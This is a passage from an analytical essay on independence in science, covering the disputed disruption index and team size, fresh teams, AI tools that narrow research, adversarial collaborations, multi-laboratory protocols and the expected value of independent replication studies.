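The same problems affect the best-known finding about teams. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017), an early version of a 2019 *Nature* article, analyzed more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. Disruption fell steadily as teams grew. Scientists working alone were as likely as teams of five to write a highly cited paper, but 72% more likely to write a highly disruptive one. Large teams also relied more on recent, popular work. Unusual combinations of journals became more common as teams grew to eight to ten people, then less common, and the largest teams had fewer than people working alone.

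Some of the difference in disruptiveness between small and large teams reflects the kind of work that large teams do. When Wu and colleagues compared the same scientist's work in teams of different sizes and adjusted for topic, about two-thirds of the difference remained. Small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large teams, so part of the apparent advantage of small teams may come from freedom to choose a project.

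Huang and Xie argue that larger teams' papers score as less disruptive mostly because they tend to cite more references. Suppose that anyone who cites a paper has a 2% chance of also citing each of its references. With 10 references, the chance of citing at least one of them is 18%. With 40, it is 55%. The paper with 40 references will score as less disruptive even if its ideas are just as new. When Huang and Xie randomly deleted references from larger teams' papers until the lists were as short as those of single authors, disruption rose with team size instead of falling.

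This test probably favors large teams. After the deletion, a later paper that cites both a large team's paper and one of the deleted references counts as citing only the team's paper. Single authors' papers keep all their references, so they don't get this advantage. Huang and Xie acknowledge that deleting references changes which earlier works are used to calculate the index, and they present the test as a diagnosis, not an estimate of a causal effect.

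They also propose a new index that scores a paper against one reference at a time and averages the results. The average score on this index rises from 0.19 for single authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. If one Nobel-winning paper and one ordinary paper are chosen at random, the new index ranks the Nobel-winning paper higher 98% of the time, compared with 73% for the old index.

Lin and colleagues reply that the new index makes almost every important paper look disruptive. Suppose 100 later papers cite a paper, and one of its references has only 40 citations. At least 60 of the 100 don't cite that reference, so the paper's score against it can't be negative. Most reference lists contain many such little-cited works, and an average that counts all references equally can hide a paper's reliance on one famous predecessor. For example, a Nobel-winning 1995 paper reported a Bose–Einstein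 condensate, an unusual state of very cold matter, in sodium shortly after another team had made one in rubidium. It scores −0.55 on the old index and +0.61 on the new one. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers with negative scores on the old index, 106 have positive scores on the new one. Huang and Xie define a version that gives highly cited references more weight, which might reduce the problem, but their main results do not use it.

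Lin and colleagues also compared papers with equally long reference lists and found that teams were still more likely than single authors to score in the bottom 5% on the old index. This is good evidence that large teams more often produce work that strongly develops earlier ideas. It does not show that they produce highly disruptive work less often, because large teams could be more common at both ends of the index.

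Because of this dispute, team size is poor evidence for premise 5. It is also a doubtful measure of closeness, since eight people who have never worked together may bring in more outside knowledge than two who have shared a laboratory for 20 years.

### New partners and old ones

*Team Assembly Mechanisms Determine Collaboration Network Structure and Team Performance* (Guimerà, Uzzi and colleagues, 2005) models how teams form using three parameters: team size, the share of newcomers, and how often experienced members return to earlier partners. In the model, these determine whether a field forms one large connected network or breaks up into small clusters, with a sharp transition between the two. *Team Assembly* (Twyman and Contractor, 2019) cites the study among several that found worse performance when people kept working with the same partners.

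However, the model does not imply that isolation is better. Amaral (2005), one of its co-authors, warned that knowledge will probably spread poorly through a medical field made up of many small, unconnected clusters, so doctors may be slow to adopt the best methods. Repeating old collaborations does harm partly because it replaces links to other groups.

*The critical role of fresh teams in creating original and multi-disciplinary research* (Zeng, Fan and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of new partners more directly, using 482,566 physics papers from 1893 to 2010. A team's freshness is the share of members who had never written a paper with anyone else on the team. If only two members of a four-person team have written a paper together before, the team's freshness is 0.5. More than half of two-person teams were completely fresh, compared with fewer than 5% of eight-person teams.

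Fresher teams wrote more disruptive papers, and researchers in a wider range of areas appeared to use those papers. Both patterns remained after Zeng and colleagues adjusted for how much the members had published. Bringing in new people mattered more than pairing up existing members who had not yet worked together. Larger teams were more disruptive when they were completely fresh, but less disruptive when they had no new members. This suggests that some of the disadvantage Wu and colleagues attributed to size may come from familiarity. Among teams of similar productivity, fresh teams received about as many citations as old ones.

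These results fit premise 5 better than any of the findings in the dispute over team size, but they are correlations. Zeng and colleagues point out that a scientist may have a new idea first and then look for new partners to pursue it. The results also depend on the old disruption index. If fresh teams cite fewer references, perhaps because they have less shared literature, they would score higher on the index without being more original.

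### Outsiders and large fields

Duede and Evans cite two other studies that link discovery to distance. In 2023, Feng Shi and Evans reported that surprising combinations of ideas tend to have more impact and often appear when scientists from one discipline publish for readers in a distant one. This resembles what happened after the star scientists' deaths, but it is a correlation in published work. Journals may accept only exceptionally good papers from outsiders, so published work may exaggerate what a typical outsider contributes.

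In the second study, published in 2021, Johan Chu and Evans reported that in fields that publish more papers each year, citations go increasingly to works that are already famous, and new papers are less likely to become central. They suggest that readers with too much to read turn to well-known works. This finding is also a correlation. The part of the study that uses the disruption index has a familiar weakness, because a larger field produces more papers that cite a given reference, and therefore a larger *R*. The finding about the concentration of citations does not depend on the index and is more convincing.

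Neither result shows that working closely together causes the problem, because people in a large field can be mostly strangers to one another. Shared attention is important in both results, as it is in Azoulay and colleagues' study. A field can become hard to enter because everyone looks to the same star scientist or the same famous papers, even if few of its members know one another.

### Near in space, far apart in ideas

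However, Yiling Lin, Carl Frey and Lingfei Wu reported in 2023 that teams working in one place produced more breakthroughs than teams spread over several places. Members of remote teams were also less likely to take part in conceptual work, such as coming up with ideas and designing the study. This is plausible because much of what scientists know is hard to write down, and a half-formed idea may be harder to share at a distance than a dataset. But the study is observational and uses the disruption index to identify breakthroughs. Scientists may also choose distant partners for projects that need a particular skill or instrument more than a new idea.

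In a 2024 study, Duede, Evans and others asked researchers how much the works they had cited had influenced them. Researchers tended to report more influence from work by people at their own university, especially when the colleague's subject was further from theirs. People's memories of what influenced them are imperfect, and a scientist may cite a colleague in a distant subject only if the work was unusually useful. But the finding suggests that nearness can help by bringing people into contact with ideas they would not have looked for.

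Working near each other is therefore different from thinking alike, and premise 5 is much more plausible when applied to researchers who think alike. Researchers in the four breathing laboratories could be on four continents and still think alike, because the heads of the laboratories trained under the same professor. If one of these researchers worked down the hall from an acoustics engineer, the engineer might ask about the noise in the exam hall, and might also suggest studying how quiet affects concentration, which the breathing researchers would not have thought of.

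Too little common ground can also be a problem. Kim and Abe (2026), in *Overlap and Topology Shape Synergy in Collective Knowledge Integration*, model knowledge as a network of linked concepts, of which each person knows one part. When two people pool what they know, they may find a shorter route between two concepts than either had alone. They have few places to join their parts if the parts barely overlap, and pooling adds little if the parts are nearly identical. In all four kinds of network that Kim and Abe tested, pooling produced the most of these shortcuts at intermediate overlap.

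They also counted concepts that neither person knew but that were linked to each person's separate knowledge and to what they shared. At intermediate overlap, these were common only in networks where most links were local. They were very rare in random networks. The model counts links and provides little evidence about whether the resulting ideas are good, so a laboratory can't use it to decide how different its next recruit should be. Still, it is consistent with the behavior of the newcomers who arrived after a star's death, who shared the subfield's questions but not its usual sources.

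The research on discovery has its own independence problem. Evans co-wrote the studies of team size, outsiders, field size and colleagues at one university, and Wu co-wrote the studies of team size and remote teams. Several of these studies use the disruption index, so a flaw in it could affect all their results. Zeng and colleagues are a separate group, and so are Azoulay and colleagues, whose main results do not use the index. This is another reason to give the study by Azoulay and colleagues the most weight.

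### Whether common AI tools narrow research

Scientists who never meet can become more alike if they all take advice from the same AI tools. In 2026, Qianyue Hao, Evans and others reported in *Nature* that scientists who use AI publish more and receive more citations, while research that uses AI covers a narrower range of topics. One explanation is that AI works best where data are already plentiful, so it draws people toward established questions. These findings are again correlations, and scientists who adopt AI may already have been more productive or worked in popular areas. The study also covers decades of machine learning, so its results may not apply to recent systems that can propose and carry out whole projects.

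*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) uses a simulation to explore when such narrowing would do harm. Each of 100 simulated scientists has a research strategy of 20 yes-or-no decisions, and the value of one decision can depend on others. In each round, scientists may copy a more successful neighbor, try a change of their own, or ask an AI tool. The tool advises on only 10 of the decisions, such as how to analyze data. It recommends the most successful scientist's current choices on those 10, regardless of what the user has chosen for the other 10.

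This tool reduced the diversity of strategies during the search by 25% on average. Moderate use still led the community to better strategies when the tool's 10 decisions had little to do with the other 10. When the two sets of decisions depended heavily on each other, the tool gave little or no benefit, and frequent use made the final result worse. Advice that suited the leader often did not suit anyone else, and scientists who used a round to ask for it lost a chance to explore.

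The tool's effect also depended on the scientists' expertise. It gave the community a fast start in every case. Communities whose members could each explore only 5 of the 20 decisions kept a small advantage at the end, but those whose members could each explore 15 often finished worse than they would have without AI, because they had settled too early. Early success in such a community would be a poor guide to whether the tool was helping.

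Fazelpour and colleagues then tried two remedies. The first recommended the choices of a randomly selected scientist from the top tenth, which helped only when the two sets of decisions were largely separate. The second was a personalized tool that used each scientist's whole strategy to suggest the one change that would improve it most. This helped in a much wider range of conditions and, with light use, kept strategies as diverse as they were without AI, or slightly more so.

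The personalized tool is highly idealized, because it has all the relevant information about a scientist's situation and nearly always gives the right advice. Real tools would depend on researchers to record details they often leave out. But the comparison shows that the harm comes from uniform advice, which AI does not have to give. In the reanalysis of finance papers, for example, AI agents tried far more versions of each analysis than a human team normally would. Whether scientists use AI to try many analyses or ask it for the standard method will probably matter more than how many of them use it.

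## Ways to keep independent checks in collaborative science

Few proposals for keeping scientific checks independent include a test of whether they make findings more reliable. Duede and Evans make four proposals, ranging from the design of universities to the design of AI, and report no such test for any of them. There is more evidence about practices that scientists already use, such as joint studies by rivals and experiments repeated in many laboratories, but some of them remove one kind of shared error and add another.

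### Universities and teaching

Duede and Evans want universities to remain physical places that mix many fields. They think scholars discover distant work through chance meetings on university committees, at their children's sports games or in the supermarket. They think online universities and European "centers of excellence", which bring together one or a few related disciplines, threaten this mixing. The proposal mainly addresses premise 5, that closeness narrows discovery. The evidence is the survey in which researchers reported more influence from colleagues at their own university whose subjects were far from theirs. Nobody has shown that researchers with such neighbors publish claims that replicate more often. Mixing fields also has a drawback, because a department with one specialist in each subject has nobody else who can check that specialist's technical work.

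Their second proposal is to treat education as an experiment, in which each student or class tries a new combination of methods and problems. Universities, rather than departments, would run the degrees, because departments tend to teach every student the same methods. This would address premise 2, that sharing methods leads to shared errors. Duede and Evans admit that some combinations will fail and that employers may not know how to assess the graduates, so they suggest a safety net. US funders already support training that links fields, such as AI and structural biology. But those programs combine fields that funders expect to fit together, which is much less risky than giving every student a new combination.

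### Rules for funders

The third proposal is a competition policy for science. A new agency, a unit within each funder, or a network of advisers would make sure that independent teams test important facts and that major projects take several approaches. Duede and Evans compare this to merger control, which they attribute to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, although the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department mainly handle it. They expect resistance from people who want to fund their own group.

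Azoulay and colleagues found that after a star scientist died, outsiders published more even in subfields where the star's collaborators had written many editorials, a sign that those collaborators edited journals. The study therefore does not support the stronger claim, made by supporters of the policy, that innovation emerges after a star's death only if the star's former students do not control top journals and grant panels.

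Duede and Evans also see DARPA as a partial model, since it funds several approaches and quickly drops all but the winners. Dropping the others quickly saves money, but it can also lead a field to abandon a good idea after a few bad results. A funder that worked this way in the 1950s would probably have dropped the bacterial theory of ulcers.

Belikov and colleagues suggest that the US National Institutes of Health could favor new studies of claims about genes by people with few social, institutional or intellectual ties to earlier studies. They tried to estimate the benefit by comparing their model's results across gene pairs, and the results were better for pairs that more communities had studied. They call this comparison a policy experiment, but it did not involve any change in funding.

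The communities chose which genes to study, so the simulation can't show what effect the policy would have. If they chose genes with strong effects, paying another community to study a weak effect might help much less than the comparison suggests. Belikov and colleagues acknowledge that observational data do not allow strong causal claims. A funder could get better evidence by choosing claims at random for an independent second study.

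Their other simulation spread papers more evenly over gene pairs. They measured unevenness with an exponent, and lowering it by 1 raised the model's score by 0.030 in one set of claims and 0.007 in the other. Lowering it from 2.0 to 1.2, the two values they use as illustrations, would therefore add about 0.02 to a score of roughly 0.67 in the first set and about 0.006 to a score of roughly 0.63 in the second. Guessing gives a score of 0.5. Some of that small gain may come from extra evidence, because the procedure adds claims to the sample year by year.

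Belikov and colleagues conclude that funders could prefer new topics to old ones. But a lower exponent means fewer gene pairs have only one claim, so the simulation is a better argument for funding the second study of a neglected pair instead of the hundredth study of a popular one.

Danchev and colleagues' study of drugs and genes led to a similar recommendation. Its press release, eLife's *Decentralising science may lead to more reliable results*, quotes Danchev's call for "decentralised and non-repeated collaboration". It also says that the automated experiments verified 45% of claims from multiple studies and 19% of claims from single studies. Those figures are margins over chance, not replication rates, and the 45% applies only to claims that typically had seven supporting papers. A funder who relied on the press release would greatly overestimate what a second study adds.

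Amaral suggests capping how much funding one researcher can control, how many manuscripts a researcher can submit each year, and how long anyone can receive money for one line of research. He also suggests stricter rules on who counts as an author. He calls these "provocative ideas" and does not test them. The caps would affect centralized communities but do little about the four breathing laboratories, whose heads could each stay under the caps while using the same dataset.

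The other two rules could backfire. A time limit might end unpopular research just before it succeeds. Stricter authorship rules would remove some senior researchers' names from papers they had influenced, so the papers would look more independent than they were.

### Open science and unfamiliar AI

Duede and Evans worry that under open science, early datasets and code crowd out alternatives. They add that funders may stop paying for datasets that seem redundant or have few users. They propose treating the upkeep of these alternatives as a fixed cost of research.

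When a field relies too heavily on one dataset, paying for a second is a better remedy than restricting access to the first, because open data make errors easier to find. Koch and colleagues found that machine learning research is concentrated on a few benchmarks, but they did not compare open datasets with closed ones, so their findings don't show that open access causes the concentration. A field can also settle on a dataset that outsiders can't see.

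The fourth proposal is to design AI to differ from human researchers. Duede and Evans describe earlier work in which researchers modeled where scientists were likely to look next, then had AI search for promising hypotheses elsewhere. Some of these hypotheses would be unfamiliar but understandable. Other systems might make predictions too complex for any human to follow, so scientists could check them only through testing.

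This could widen discovery, but an AI system that learns from published papers may also learn their shared errors. A system that read all ten breathing papers would find no mention of the quiet room. Duede and Evans themselves warn that most AI in science uses similar designs, so several systems may make the same mistake.

AI can also help check existing results. *AI assisted teams outperform AI led teams but not human only team* describes an experiment that randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which tried to reproduce published findings. Teams that used ChatGPT as an assistant did better than teams that let it lead, but no better than teams without it. AI has improved quickly, so newer systems might change that ranking.

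### Studies that rivals design together

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree beforehand on what each side predicts. Each side has a reason to look for mistakes in the other's work, which counters the problem described in premise 3, that close colleagues become too confident in one another's work.

Researchers with conflicting results can work together to explain them. In 2010 Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported that Americans' everyday happiness rose with income up to about $75,000 a year and then leveled off. In 2021 Matthew Killingsworth reported that it kept rising well beyond $200,000. *Income and emotional well-being* (Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers, 2023) describes how Killingsworth and Kahneman looked for an explanation of both results, with Barbara Mellers as facilitator.

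Daniel Kahneman and Matthew Killingsworth suspected that extra income stops helping only an unhappy minority. To test this, they reanalyzed Killingsworth's data, about 1.7 million reports that 33,391 employed adults had made on their phones. They measured how steeply happiness rose with the logarithm of income at several percentiles of happiness. At the 15th percentile, where 85% of people with similar incomes are happier, the slope fell from 1.90 below $100,000 to 0.34 above it. At the 30th percentile, it hardly changed, from 1.33 to 1.21.

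Both original studies had missed this pattern. Kahneman and Deaton used yes-or-no questions, such as whether people had smiled a lot the day before. High earners gave 89% of the possible happy answers, so the questions could identify unhappy people but not separate happy people from very happy ones. Killingsworth used a finer scale but looked only at averages, which hid the flattening among the least happy.

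The explanation is convincing, but the reanalysis used one side's data, so it was not an independent study and would share any bias in who answered the phone surveys. Deaton did not take part. Killingsworth and colleagues also found that happiness rose faster above $100,000 among the happiest people. They had not predicted this, and the evidence is weaker (p = 0.023 in one of five comparisons).

Other adversarial collaborations have been less decisive. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska et al., 2025) tested both theories on 256 people. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions, and neutral teams collected and analyzed the data. Global neuronal workspace theory predicts a burst of activity in the prefrontal cortex both when an image appears and when it disappears, but none of the 655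 electrodes there showed this pattern. Integrated information theory predicts that areas at the back of the brain stay synchronized while a person sees the image, but the synchronization was brief.

Ferrante and colleagues gave no overall verdict, and *Beyond Cortical Signatures* notes that supporters of the first theory have published their own interpretation of the data. According to Nautilus' *Inside the big bet on consciousness*, Kahneman, who advised the project, thought such work could be valuable even if the adversaries never changed their minds, because other people might change theirs.

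Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most said the work was harder than usual but the result was better than their other research, and nobody said it was worse. About 34% reported that they or their adversary had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and the rest said it was complicated. Nobody said the results favored the other side. The scholars were judging their own work, and all of them had finished or nearly finished their projects. Isch and colleagues did not measure whether the findings replicate.

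AI might make adversarial collaborations easier to start. In *AI Assists Adversarial Collaboration in Debate on Minority Salience*, language models organized the two sides' claims and drafted experiments, which the researchers then refined and ran. The two sides' confidence in the main hypotheses converged, but the researchers did not compare the project with a collaboration that did not use AI.

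Adversarial collaboration can also reduce independence by replacing two studies of different designs with one that both sides accept, so any assumption they share goes untested. Supporters and skeptics of group selection could have worked together in good faith and still built models that made group selection look weak.

### Many laboratories with one protocol

Some projects repeat the same experiment in many laboratories. *Reproducibility of in vivo electrophysiological measurements in mice* (Banga, Benson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that ten laboratories in the International Brain Laboratory, a neuroscience collaboration, ran 121 times in total. They used the same surgery, training, equipment and software, and aimed electrodes at the same spot in the brains of mice that were making visual decisions. They counted a result as reproducible if an analyst could not tell which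 laboratory it came from.

After quality checks, basic measures such as how often neurons fired met this standard, but the share of neurons that responded to the image or to the mouse's choice did not always. Electrodes entered the brain an average of 0.36 millimeters from the planned point. Banga and colleagues consider this level of agreement an upper bound for the field, since uncoordinated laboratories will probably differ more.

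Anne Churchland, a member of the collaboration, writes in The Transmitter's *Reproducibility is a team sport* that machine learning programs failed to identify which laboratory had produced the data. This is good evidence that the laboratories' data matched, but the data would also have matched if the shared training routine or software had contained an error.

Standardizing a protocol can make laboratories agree more but make their average result less accurate. Suppose a protocol introduces an error with variance 1, and each laboratory adds its own independent error, also with variance 1. If ten laboratories use the same protocol, the error in their average has a variance of 1 + 1/10, or 1.1. If each laboratory instead designs its own protocol, with unrelated errors, the work may be less consistent. Even if this doubles the variance of each laboratory's own error to 2, the variance of the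 average is only (1 + 2)/10, or 0.3. The average is more accurate, although the variance between the laboratories' results has risen from 1 to 3.

Standardizing protocols does not always make results agree. *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior* reports that treatment effects differed between laboratories for a sawfly and a flour beetle, even though the laboratories had matched their protocols. It also cites a study of drugs in mice in which a common protocol greatly reduced such differences, and an analysis of ecology experiments in which similar methods did not consistently help. According to *Meta-analysis of variation suggests that embracing variability improves both replicability and generalizability*, one reason standardizing can fail is that strict control within a study can make its result specific to that laboratory's conditions.

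Researchers can vary conditions on purpose. For example, laboratories might all measure exam marks in the same way but choose their own rooms, schedules and instructions. A laboratory working alone can widen its margin of error to allow for how much results usually differ between laboratories. According to *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, this adjustment removed many spurious results in one analysis, with little loss of statistical power. But it requires an estimate of how much results differ between laboratories, and most animal research doesn't have one.

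### Rules for reusing data

Researchers can guard against chance findings by holding back part of a dataset. Ferrante and colleagues used a third of their participants to choose the best analyses and kept the other two-thirds for the final test. The owners of a public dataset could similarly release one part and test researchers' findings on the rest. A chance finding in the open part would reach significance in the same direction in the held-back part only about one time in 40.

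Holding back data leaves a smaller open sample, which makes weak effects harder to find. The held-back data also become less useful with repeated testing, because researchers adjust their next hypotheses based on the published results. Holding back half of the 2,000 exam records would not reveal the quiet room's effect, since it affected both halves. A new sample is better. Researchers who use the NHANES health survey, for example, could test associations from earlier years on people who joined later. But removing an error like the quiet room's also requires new methods.

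Registered access would require researchers to record their hypotheses and planned analyses before they receive the data. Researchers could still register as many hypotheses as they liked, but readers could count the tests, including those that nobody published. Heath et al. and Suchak et al. could correct only for tests that other researchers had published.

Registration takes time, and whoever controls access could turn critics away. Requiring it could also exclude outsiders who want to look for flaws but have no particular hypothesis. Recording every request without the power to refuse any would avoid most of these problems. The statistical case for both rules is strong, but it does not show how researchers would behave under them.

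### When to pay for a second study

Independence has drawbacks. Repeated collaborations are more productive because the people involved already know one another's skills and have agreed on methods. Money spent on an independent second study can't be used to test another claim, and in animal research, duplication also uses more animals. *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* points out that regulations forbid unnecessary duplicate experiments, on the assumption that the original results would hold up in other laboratories.

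A second study is worth doing if its result could change what people do. For example, a school might adopt a practice if it is more likely to work than not. Adopting a practice that works gains 100 points, adopting one that does not loses 100, and doing nothing gains nothing. As in earlier examples, an independent study is positive 80% of the time if the claim that the practice works is true and 20% of the time if it is false, so the result multiplies or divides the odds by 4. The study can change the school's decision only if the claim starts with a probability between 20% and 80%. The school gains an average of 30 points from the study if the starting probability is 50%, 10 points if it is 30%, and nothing if it is 10% or 95%.

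Published claims with one supporting study often fall near the middle of that range. About half of the findings in the SCORE project replicated, and *Only about half of social science findings held up when retested* (Dolan, 2026) reports similar success rates across the social sciences. New ideas usually start with lower odds of being true, so when the stakes are equal, an independent second study of a published claim will often be worth more than the first study of a new idea. But if the new idea has a 30% chance of being true and the stakes are five times as high, its first study is worth 50 points, compared with 30 for the second study of a claim with a 50% chance of being true.

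A funder can also wait for the first results before deciding which claims to test again. The table compares four ways to allocate 100 studies among claims that each have a 30% chance of being true.

| Plan | Claims tested | Total gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| One study of each claim | 100 | 1,000 |
| Two independent studies of each claim | 50 | 820 |
| An independent second study only if the first is positive | about 72 | about 1,190 |
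| A second study only if the first is positive, but with the same errors, so it always agrees | about 72 | about 725 |

The best plan is to test many claims once and have independent teams repeat the positive results. If the second team shares all the first team's errors, repeating positive results is worse than repeating nothing, because the follow-up studies cost money without changing any decisions.

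The ranking depends on how much harm a false claim does. If adopting a useless practice lost only 50 points, testing each claim once would gain 1,700 points, compared with about 1,290 for repeating the positive results. The calculation also leaves out the new questions that first studies raise. Independent repetition is therefore most valuable for claims that people are about to act on and that would do great harm if wrong, such as the claim that a new medical treatment works.
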